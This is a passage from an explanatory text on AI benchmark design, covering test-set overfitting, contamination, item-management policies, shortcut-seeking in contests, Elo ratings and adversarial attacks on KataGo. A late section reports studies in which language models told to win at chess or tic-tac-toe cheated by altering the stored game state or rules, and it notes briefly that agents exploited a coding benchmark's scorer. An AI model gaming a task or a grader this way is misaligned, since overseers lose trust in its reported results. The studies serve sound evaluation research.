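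These experiments can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score on new items by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would need new items from exactly the same source as the old ones. Researchers came close to having such items for MNIST, whose original test set had 60,000 digits. They had used only 10,000 of these, and Yadav and Bottou later identified the other 50,000. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that Yadav and Bottou found no overfitting on MNIST either.

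### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions offer a cleaner test on a much larger scale. Kaggle normally splits the test items at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit answers for all of them without knowing which is which, and see only their public score until the contest ends. The private score decides the winner. The Netflix Prize worked similarly, using half of about three million secret ratings for the running leaderboard and half for the final result. Since both parts come from the same source, a public score well above the private one is a sign of overfitting.

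Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In 33 of these, the two scores rose together almost one for one. The exception had a faulty split between public and private items.

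The best submissions deserve more suspicion because their makers have had the most feedback. Yet among the top tenth of submissions in the four most popular contests, public and private scores differed by about 1 point at most, and not always in the expected direction. The speech recognition contest, one of the four, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. If those items had been yes-or-no questions, a single attacker could have used that many random answer sheets to score nearly 99 percent on them. The real participants' best entries scored slightly higher on the private items than on the public ones.

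Roelofs and colleagues found traces of overfitting. In many contests, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce, most often among the top submissions. But with over 100,000 test items, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable, and these gaps were too small to affect the contests' conclusions. The contests with large average gaps had either a bad split or very few independent test items. One drew its test data from the brain recordings of only seven people, and another had 90 public items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting.

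Later Kaggle data looks much the same. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of the site's first 15 years, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though both can vary considerably.

Small average gaps between public and private scores can still change who wins. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, where a team that had tuned its settings semi-automatically to the public score fell from first place to eighth on the private ranking. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, compares the agents with the private leaderboards because human submissions had sometimes overfitted the public ones.

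Kaggle discourages participants from overfitting. It limits how often they can submit, and they know that a separate set of items will decide the prize. A developer who announces a score on a public benchmark faces neither restraint, so overfitting may be a bigger problem on ordinary leaderboards than the Kaggle evidence suggests.

### Why there was so little overfitting

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls this the leaderboard principle and assumes that a researcher cares only whether a model has beaten the previous best. Such a researcher ignores most of the information that the attack depends on. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit people who use small changes in the score to tune dozens of settings, as the Higgs team did.

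Mania and colleagues propose that the models are too similar to overfit much. They compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models item by item. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the pictures. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been only 62 percent. When models are similar, a set of test items that happens to inflate one model's score tends to inflate the others' too, so trying a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score.

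By a standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures can measure about 257,000 models to within 1 point, with 95 percent confidence, provided nobody chose the models using earlier scores. Taking the models' similarity into account raises that number about fourfold, which is a useful but modest gain. Because the number is large even without this gain, trying many models on a big test is fairly safe. The serious danger comes from using earlier scores to construct the next submission.

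Another explanation is that ImageNet researchers had far fewer possible answer sheets to choose from. The random-sheet attack builds an answer sheet directly, while they trained networks on the training pictures and took whatever answers came out. Mania and colleagues also cite evidence that having many categories helps. In a yes-or-no test, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but in a test with 1,000 categories it rules out only one of them. Mania and colleagues think the explanations probably work together, and no experiment has yet separated them.

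### What language models changed

These explanations concern answers that leak through scores. They don't apply when the test items themselves are in the training data. Developers now train language models on much of the web, which is often where the tests came from. Bansal and Maini (2025) note in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that MATH, a popular mathematics test, uses contest problems available online, and that MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, draws on practice questions for the GRE and for US medical licensing exams. A developer can contaminate a model with such questions without downloading the benchmark.

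*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an early test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. Memorisation is the obvious explanation, but twenty problems are a small sample, and the comparison assumes that the old and new problems were equally hard.

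Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption more carefully in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new word problems that match the widely used school mathematics test GSM8K in style and difficulty. Because people wrote the new problems from scratch, no existing model could have trained on them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and in several model families the drop appeared at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, and every model could solve many of the new problems.

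GSM1k resembles the ImageNet experiment in design, but its score drops were less even. The ImageNet models all lost similar amounts, so they kept their ranking. On GSM1k, some families lost several points while others lost nothing, which can reorder models that were close together. The 2026 paper *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* concludes that such reordering is rare. A designer who only needs a ranking can therefore tolerate more contamination than one who reports how much a model can do, but the ranking is least reliable when the top models have similar scores.

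Even if developers removed every leaked item, some models would still be better prepared for the test than others, as Hardt describes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this preparation training on the test task. A developer may train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions or school mathematics problems without using any items from the test. This isn't cheating, and it may produce a more useful model.

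Preparing every model in the same way, as Hardt proposes, can show how much of a lead comes from practice. Suppose an older model scores 50 percent and a newer one 60. If both score 65 after further training on the same practice questions, the newer model's lead came from its preparation. If the newer one still leads by 10 points, it is probably the better model for that task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this adjustment to dozens of language models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Newer models had beaten older ones trained with the same amount of computing power, but this advantage largely disappeared after the adjustment.

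That result applies to the models and tests in the study and doesn't cover gains from more computing power. But it shows that a score on a fixed test can rise for years partly because developers have learned what tests look like. New questions in the same format can't correct for this, because a model trained on that format will do well on them too.

### Four ways to manage the items

A designer who expects leaks can publish the items anyway, keep them private, replace them regularly, or replace most of them and keep a shared core.

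| Policy | What it protects | What it costs | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | Anyone can rerun the test and inspect the items | No protection against contamination | Developers, to keep the items out of training |
| Private items | Scores, as long as the items stay secret | Outsiders can't inspect the items | The tester, and any company that receives the items |
| Regularly replaced items | Scores on each new edition | Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable | The tester, to keep quality and difficulty steady |
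| Replaced items with a shared core | New items against leaks, and some comparison across editions | The core is open to leaks and gives only a rough link | The tester, and everyone who handles the core |

**Public items.** HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford, publishes its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring. Truong and colleagues rate it high on trust and low on protection from contamination. Publishing the items also lets outsiders help the designer find faulty ones.

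**Private items.** NIST publishes its face-recognition testing protocols and results but keeps the test data secret from the companies it tests, often even after an evaluation has ended. Truong and colleagues recommend that AI benchmarks in general also keep their items private, while publicly explaining what the test measures, how it works and why its scores are valid. They follow the example of the SAT, the US college admissions test, whose makers keep the questions confidential but publish test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

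Truong and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with the SAT. A student remembers only a little of a test, but a commercial language model runs on its developer's computers, so the tester has to send every question there in full, and the developer can log it and train on it later. After one run, the questions stay private only if the developer keeps its word. Testers could avoid this problem by running the model on their own machines, but commercial developers rarely hand over their models.

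A private test set can also be too small. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a benchmark for search engines, compared a public leaderboard based on 5,793 queries with results on a private set of 45. With the same kind of relevance labels, the top public entry ranked third or fourth on average on the private set, depending on the metric. This could be a sign of overfitting, but any ranking based on 45 queries is uncertain. Keeping test items private also doesn't prevent selective reporting.

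The tester's own interests also matter. Scale AI sells training data to developers and also runs SEAL, a set of private leaderboards. Bansal and Maini reproduce a screenshot that shows OpenAI and Cohere, whose models SEAL ranks, as Scale AI customers. They want testers to disclose such relationships and to separate the people who make training data from those who judge the models, though they don't claim that SEAL's rankings are biased.

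Bansal and Maini also argue that a tester acting in good faith could favour its customers by accident. They simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the experts of two rival data companies. They had each expert write answers to 10,000 instructions, then trained a copy of the same small model on each set. Both experts then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51 percent of the time, and Claude did so 61 percent of the time.

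Bansal and Maini calculate a separate bias for each judge, but both figures come from the same disagreement over 93 answers. Claude was biased if the two pupils were equally good, but if Claude's pupil was better, GPT-4o may have favoured its own. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can decide which pupil wins, but not which judge was biased. Language models may also be a poor stand-in for a company's human experts.

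Replacing test items regularly limits how long each one has to leak, and it lets the designer publish the old ones. But the designer has to keep writing good items of the same difficulty, which is hard. The same models scored more than 10 points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original. The cleanest way to compare scores across editions is to run the old systems on the new edition, which works only while somebody can still run them.

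When a test's items are replaced each year, keeping a shared core in every edition still allows some comparison between years. Suppose each edition has 200 core items and 800 new ones. Last year's best system got 75 percent of the core and 70 percent of the rest, or 71 percent overall. This year's got 80 percent of the core and 68 percent of the rest, or 70.4 percent overall. The total fell slightly, but the higher core score suggests that the new system is better and that this year's new items are harder.

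With only 200 core items, the 5-point lead could be due to chance. If the two systems disagree on 30 of them, the paired formula from the previous section gives a standard error of about 2.7 points. The core items may also have leaked, and the newer system could be scoring higher because it memorized them. The designer can check for this by running both systems on the same new items. If the newer system leads on the core items but not on the new ones, the core items have probably leaked and need replacing.

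Private or frequently replaced items are probably worth the extra work when a test has to support claims about current ability. Public items have worked well for a long time for comparing methods that all learn from the same training data, as in the ImageNet years.

### When to correct a test and when to retire it

A benchmark can stop working because its items have leaked, are faulty, or have become too easy. All three problems can produce a leaderboard that no longer separates the best systems, but they need different remedies. Leaked items need to be replaced, a careless answer key needs to be corrected, and a test that has become too easy needs harder items.

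SWE-bench Verified had two of these problems. It consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had screened. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, and Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describe the audit's findings. Frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that in at least 59.4 percent of them, the automated tests rejected correct fixes.

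That comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The 59.4 percent can't be applied to all 500 items, because OpenAI deliberately looked at the ones that models found hardest. The same choice means that the audit was unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests that accept a wrong repair, since models would tend to pass those items. (Some agents have exploited the scorer directly, which is a separate problem.)

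Leaks and faulty tests together make high scores hard to interpret. The faulty tests were written to accept the original repairs. If they rejected all other reasonable repairs, a system that hadn't memorised the originals would stall at around 84 percent, and its developers might think the remaining problems were simply difficult. A system that had memorised the originals could score higher, so near the top of the leaderboard an extra point may be better evidence of memorisation than of skill. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

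Epoch had meanwhile corrected one of its own tests, FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 it released a second version of the hardest level, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, down from 50 at its launch in July 2025. Correcting the test made sense because the best systems still had room to improve on the valid problems. However, scores on the original 50 problems aren't strictly comparable with scores on the corrected 43.

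The corrected tier then became too easy within three months. The best score at launch had been about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one problem in the corrected set (97.6 percent), and then solved the one that no AI system had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

A good test can saturate without anyone cheating. MNIST did when the best models misread only a few barely legible digits. A designer can recognise saturation when the gaps between the leading systems are smaller than their standard errors and the items those systems still miss are mostly faulty or ambiguous. A high score alone isn't enough evidence, because contamination can also produce one. Before retiring a test as solved, the designer should check that the leading systems do equally well on new items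 of the same kind. If they don't, the items need replacing, and the task may still be far from solved.

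## Choosing a single score to win by, such as matches won

A fixed test like FrontierMath Tier 4 stops being useful once systems can solve every problem in it. A contest that counts matches won can stay hard for longer, because the opponents improve too. Whether it counts matches or correct answers, a single score also determines what competitors work on.

### Where the effort goes

People who want a higher score work first on whatever raises it with the least effort. Suppose a team has 100 hours before a contest. Each hour spent improving the target ability adds 0.1 points to its score. The team has also found a trick that helps only under this contest's rules. Each hour spent on the trick adds 0.4 points, up to a limit of 20 points.

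Work on the trick raises the score four times as fast as work on the ability, so the team spends 50 hours on the trick and gets all 20 points. It spends the remaining 50 hours on the ability, which adds 5 points.

| | With the trick | Without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the trick | 50 | 0 |
| Hours on the ability | 50 | 100 |
| Rise in the score | 25 points | 10 points |
| Part due to better ability | 5 points | 10 points |

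With the trick available, the team's score rises two and a half times as much as it would otherwise, but the ability improves only half as much. This can happen without anyone on the team being dishonest. A rival that spent all its time on the ability would have the better system but lose by 15 points.

A single score does no such damage when improving the ability is the fastest way to raise the score. If the trick added 0.05 points an hour, the team would ignore it, and score and ability would rise together. If it added 0.4 points an hour up to a limit of 40, the team would spend all 100 hours on it. With the limit at 20, the ranking would reflect ability again once every team had the trick, because it would no longer give anyone a lead. Newcomers would still have to spend 50 hours on it before they could compete.

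The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the same problem in 1991 for employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A large bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. A benchmark designer can't drop the score, but can attach less money and prestige to it, or look for shortcuts that raise it and remove them.

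### Chollet's shortcut rule

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, describes a "shortcut rule" in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. People who focus on one success metric will achieve it, he writes, but at the expense of everything in the system that the metric leaves out. His rule is about the effect on what people build, not the effect on the measure, which is the subject of Goodhart's law.

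Chollet's example is the Netflix Prize. Netflix offered a million dollars but never used the winning system, because it was too complicated and needed too much computing power. The winners achieved their accuracy without cheating, but the contest gave them no reason to make the system cheap to run or easy to maintain. Chollet adds that companies can rarely use the winning models from Kaggle contests either.

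The rule may also apply to Chollet's own benchmark. He defines intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills, but in 2024 and 2025 the ARC Prize leaderboard ranked entries only by the share of puzzles they solved. Hackett describes in *The biggest mistake in AI research* how the first-placed team in 2024 scored 53.5 percent by training a language model on many artificial puzzles, then training it further on variations of each test puzzle. The 2025 winners scored 24 percent on a harder edition by modifying that system and producing more and better artificial puzzles. Hackett argues that the later system was probably less intelligent by Chollet's definition, because it needed more training data.

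Entrants had to run their systems offline with limited resources, so efficiency counted a little. Chollet also values the method more than Hackett does, because he regards a system that keeps learning during the test as an advance over one that only retrieves what it learned beforehand. They disagree about whether the winners took a shortcut or made progress on the target ability, and nobody can tell which from the score.

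Chollet claims that people will choose an unintelligent solution to a fixed task "100% of the time", because such a solution is always easier to find. ImageNet gives some reason to doubt this. The ranking of its network designs carried over to the new categories in ImageNot, so the designers had evidently found more than tricks for one collection of pictures. His claim seems most reliable where there is an easier substitute for the ability being tested, as there was in chess.

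### What tournaments did to computer chess

Early AI researchers chose chess because they thought a machine would have to think to play it well. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Newell and Simon wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons (Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*), but a tournament result depends only on the moves.

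The programs that won tournaments used minimax search. Such a program lays out its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, to a certain depth. It scores each final position by how good it looks, then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move best for them. A refinement called alpha–beta pruning skips lines of play that can't affect the choice.

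Minimax was easy to program, and it played better on each faster computer without any new ideas. The main alternative was to examine only a few promising moves, as people do. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the US computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned that alternative. Ensmenger thinks steady progress mattered to a field that had often failed to keep its promises. Chess ratings and yearly tournaments let programmers show their progress in numbers, which researchers working on language or reasoning could not do.

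John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that the field's fixation on tournaments had come "at scientific cost". He made the argument in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review that *Science* printed a month after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Researchers liked to call chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use for experiments. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

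He named three things that human players do and that harder problems than chess also require:

- They examine only promising moves. Chess programs gave this up around 1969, because early programs sometimes threw out good moves and a position has only about 40 moves to check. (McCarthy later added a note that Deep Blue did some of it deep in its search.)
- They reject a move by analogy with a similar one that has already failed. An early Soviet program could do this, but later programs spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
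- They divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and then consider how the parts interact. McCarthy thought people would play almost as well on a board 32 squares wide, where the programs of the time could not have searched deeply.

McCarthy had seen programs use search to solve a problem that was meant to require planning. In 1974 Hans Berliner published a chess position to show that programs needed an overall strategy. White wins by walking the king around a chain of pawns and capturing one of them, a plan that a person can work out without following every line of play. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989), he reports asking several entrants in that year's world computer championship to try the position on their programs. All the programs solved it within three to twenty seconds by brute force, helped by a stored table of positions they had already examined.

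He also complained that the people who wrote chess programs were sportsmen and businessmen, with little interest in publishing how their programs worked. Deep Blue's makers dismantled it after the match and, according to Ensmenger, never explained how it worked well enough to satisfy researchers.

### The reply that search was an advance

Some chess programmers agreed with much of this criticism but thought it undervalued search. Several of them debated it on a conference panel, published as *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991). Jonathan Schaeffer counted the power of brute force as a discovery in its own right. Chess had also produced methods that worked elsewhere, such as iterative deepening, in which a program searches to a shallow depth and then repeatedly searches deeper. David Wilkins considered the number of useful results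 remarkable for a subject with so little funding.

Match results could also show that experts' advice was wrong. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who worked on Deep Blue's predecessor Deep Thought, told the panel that strong human players had revised the program's rules for judging positions several times, without significant improvement, and that some revisions had made it play worse. He preferred to let experts say which features mattered and to work out each feature's weight statistically from records of good games.

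Schaeffer himself was not sure the results justified the effort. Because a faster program won more games, people spent their time making part of a program 10 percent faster instead of building one that could learn, which would take years and might not work. This is the same choice as in the 100-hour example, with speed as the trick. Unlike the trick in that example, speed did make the programs better at chess, so it was a shortcut only for researchers whose target was general intelligence.

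Schaeffer, a leading researcher, also expected existing methods to fall short of the world champion for a long time. Six years later, Deep Blue won with a minimax search of about 200 million positions a second, and the match showed that he was wrong.

The record shows that tournaments steered research towards search, but not how much the neglected methods would have achieved. Go offers a partial comparison. A position in Go can have up to 361 moves, far too many for brute force, so strong Go programs such as KataGo use a neural network to suggest promising moves for the search to explore. The desire to win pushed chess programmers away from selecting moves but required Go programmers to do it, because the method that took the least effort differed between the two games.

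As a remedy, McCarthy wanted tournaments to admit only programs with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines. Teams could then no longer win by using faster hardware, and choosing moves more cleverly would have become an easier way to improve.

### Robot soccer and rescue

Robot contests were supposed to get AI out of the laboratory, where researchers could arrange conditions to suit their systems. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) describes how the contests recreated this problem. Organisers of robot soccer have to write detailed rules on matters such as foot size and camera placement, and teams look for gaps in them.

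In RoboCup's small-size league, a team's performance depended heavily on fast wheels that drive in any direction and on devices for kicking and dribbling. The kicker can shoot the ball from anywhere on the field, so fast that it looks and sounds more like a pool ball than a soccer ball. The dribbler brushes the ball from above so that it moves with the robot in any direction. Neither device has a counterpart in human soccer. Anderson and colleagues argue that both are easier to develop than good AI and drew effort away from it.

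The 2005 scoring rules of RoboCup Rescue, a contest in which robots search a mock disaster site for simulated victims, had a more obvious flaw. A team could multiply its score by detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. After spotting a victim through the robot's camera, a human operator could flag the same victim again with heat, motion and carbon dioxide sensors. Extra sensors can help confirm that a victim is real and alive, but the rules rewarded their use even when they gave the operator no new information. For a team that could afford the sensors, this could be an easier way to gain points than finding a second victim in difficult terrain.

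Such rules can be hard to fix the following year, because teams had a great deal of influence over the rules of robot soccer and wanted their specialised equipment to stay useful. In the 100-hour example, the team with the trick leads a rival that worked only on the ability by 25 points to 10. If the organisers ban the trick, the team drops to 5 points and trails by 5, so it will argue against a ban. The more teams that have invested in the trick, the more will oppose banning it.

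In the rescue contest, most teams steered their robots at least partly by remote control. Those teams would not have gained from greater rewards for autonomy, and rule changes tended not to encourage it. Spectators also mattered because the event was expensive, and the kicking devices helped to pay for it by making soccer matches fast and exciting.

Disputes over the rules could become petty. At RoboCup 1999, one of the paper's three writers had to repaint the centre lines at two in the morning because a team had shown that they were 2 millimetres too wide and claimed that its vision system couldn't cope. The contest was meant to encourage adaptable robots, which should be able to handle such a small difference.

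Anderson and colleagues rely on their experience as participants and organisers and don't measure how much effort went into each device. They also help run a competing contest, HuroCup, which adds up scores from several events. Their examples still show that the people who set a contest's rules should not all be people who stand to win it.

### What a match result measures

A match result shows who won on the day. To turn many results into a measure of strength, chess and many other games use Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the expected score of A is

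*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Only the difference between the ratings matters.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

After each game, a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score and *K* is a constant that controls how fast ratings change. With *K* at 20, a player rated 100 points above the opponent gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat. Chatbot ratings often use the closely related Bradley–Terry model.

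Short series are noisy. Suppose one side wins only 40 percent of games, with no draws, which puts it about 70 points behind. It wins a best-of-seven series if it gets its fourth win before its opponent does. The chance of that is

0.4⁴ × (1 + 4 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.6² + 20 × 0.6³) ≈ 0.29

where the four terms in brackets cover series in which it loses zero, one, two or three games. The weaker side therefore wins 29 percent of such series. In a match of 101 games, its chance falls to about 2 percent. Smaller differences need far more games. A lead of 10 points means an expected score of 51.4 percent, and it takes almost 5,000 games without draws before that lead is twice its standard error. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov rested on six games, which Ensmenger notes were too few even to give it an Elo rating.

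Playing more games reduces the noise in a rating, but the rating still only measures a player relative to the others. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out that adding 100 points to every player's rating changes none of the predictions. If every program in a league improves equally, their ratings stay the same. The paper could avoid this problem because it studied Hex, which an existing program plays perfectly on small boards. It set perfect play at zero and measured every other player from there. Most games have no perfect player to use as a reference.

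### When the choice of opponents decides the ranking

A single rating can also hide who beats whom. Suppose three programs play 100 games against each of the others, with these numbers of wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65 | 45 | 110 |
| B | 35 | – | 45 | 80 |
| C | 55 | 55 | – | 110 |

When every pair plays equally often, Elo ratings fitted to the results rank players by total wins. A and C have 110 wins each, so they get the same rating, although C beats both of its opponents and A beats only one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a tie of this kind and warns that near-copies of a player can distort ratings. If B's developer enters a second copy of B, A gains 65 wins and C gains 55. A then leads by 175 wins to 165, even though C still beats every opponent.

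In some games, results can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each program in such a cycle wins 70 percent of its games against the next. If all pairs play equally often, all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50 percent for every match. If A and C never meet, A's rating settles about 147 points above B's, and B's about 147 above C's. Elo then predicts that A will score 84 percent against C, when it would score 30. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves more generally that when results don't fit the Elo model, the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair plays. Whoever arranges the matches can therefore change the ranking without changing the programs.

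This matters more in some games than in others. According to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), researchers consider chess, shogi and Go mostly free of cycles, while the video game StarCraft II has many. But the paper on social choice theory cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in records of human chess.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a finding that many real games resemble a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles at that skill level. Middling players form many cycles, weak players form few and the strongest form the fewest. Experiments with KataGo show that the top of a league table can still be unreliable, even though this pattern suggests that cycles are mainly a problem in the middle.

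### Beating a champion without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves, but Wang and colleagues trained new programs, called adversaries, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries learned only from their own moves, so they learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. They could also look up what KataGo's network would do in any position, but they couldn't see inside the network.

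One adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9 percent of games, but only against KataGo playing with little search. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained an adversary again.

The next adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, apparently because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. This adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at a setting far stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the adversary still won 72 percent. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

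KataGo beats the best professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat both of the adversaries that beat KataGo. This cycle includes one of the world's strongest players, contrary to what the spinning top would suggest. In a league of only KataGo and the ring-capturing adversary, a 97 percent win rate would place the adversary about 600 Elo points above KataGo, and a reader of the league table would mistake a program that loses to amateurs for the best Go player in the world.

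The ring attack came from practising against a frozen copy of the champion, which no normal competitor gets to do. But it also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Frozen opponents are still a problem in a benchmark because they give developers an unchanging target to train against. A designer who uses one should keep it private or test against several different opponents.

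The weakness proved hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The improved program defended well against the original adversary, but a newly trained one won 56 percent of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo used a great deal of search.
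- Nine rounds of alternating training, in which each side learned to beat the other's latest version, produced a KataGo that handled all the earlier attacks. Another adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, then won 81 percent of games against it at a moderate search setting.
- A Go program with a different kind of neural network fell to ring attacks too.

More search helped in some cases, but none of the defences stopped new adversaries. People find the new versions of the ring attack similar and about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because playing only against similar opponents may never expose certain mistakes. If so, even an enormous number of wins can fail to reveal a serious weakness that all the opponents share.

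In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told several reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem before answering) to win at chess against a strong program. Unlike the adversaries, which won by making legal moves, some of these models interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay the program.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) found similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe. The most common form of cheating was to change the stored state of the game, though some models tried to alter the rules or weaken the opponent. When told not to lose, models often left the game. The opponent used a program written to play perfectly, and perfect play never loses at tic-tac-toe, so the models could not have won honestly. The experiment therefore shows what models may do when told to achieve the impossible, but not how often they would cheat in a game they could win fairly.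 Whether or not a fair win is possible, a table that lists only wins would count a tampered game as a victory.

### What matches do better than fixed tests

Despite these problems, matches have advantages over a list of questions, most obviously that they don't run out of difficulty. A system can answer every question on a test, but in a contest it still has to beat the next opponent. Organisers can also make the task harder. RoboCup removed the walls that kept robots on the field and the coloured markers that helped them work out where they were, and it changed the size of the field as robots became more mobile. Such changes make results from different years harder to compare, but they keep a contest useful after the original task has become easy.

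A contest also gives a field regular evidence about which methods work. Tony Marsland, another member of the 1991 chess panel, described twenty years of computer championships as a long series of experiments. He said they had proved that programs were improving and identified the methods responsible, and he wanted theorem provers and translation systems to compete in the same way. The championships did identify methods that won chess games, but showing that those methods were useful for anything else required separate evidence, such as the spread of iterative deepening to other search problems.

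Matches can also test adaptation, because an opponent can respond to what a system does. An opponent that was free to search for weaknesses found KataGo's trouble with rings. No fixed set of Go problems had exposed it, and billions more positions of the usual kind might not have either. Such adversaries would ruin a league table, but they are very useful as testers, provided that nobody mistakes their wins for general skill.

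Public contests also make failure hard to hide. Researchers seldom publish experiments that went wrong, but everyone at a contest can see a robot fall over. Anderson and colleagues value this, although they admit that spectators may not be able to tell why it fell. Contests also have a fixed date, so a team can't keep adjusting its robot until it works and then report only that run. A public win is less informative if the winner keeps its methods secret, as Deep Blue's history shows.

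Wilkins proposed to the same panel a contest that would keep these advantages and remove many of the shortcuts. Programs would receive the rules only when the match began. The organisers might use an ordinary chessboard and pieces but announce new ways of moving and capturing and a new objective. The programs would play a long series under time limits, working out for themselves which positions were good. Since the programmers couldn't know the game in advance, they couldn't tune a search for it or fill the program with expert advice. In the 100-hour example, time spent on a trick for one set of rules would probably be wasted, and the team would do better to work on a program that can learn.

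## Ranking chatbots by votes and judged wins

Wilkins wanted a chess contest in which programs would learn the rules only when play began. Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) does something similar for language models, because its visitors make up the questions on the spot. A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both before choosing the better one, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, nobody can judge a model by its reputation.

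Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* why the site asks visitors to choose between two answers instead of scoring each out of ten. Different people would use the scale differently, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. In return for voting, visitors get free use of leading models. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes.

### How votes become ratings

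Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each language model a single score *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*_B − *s*_A))

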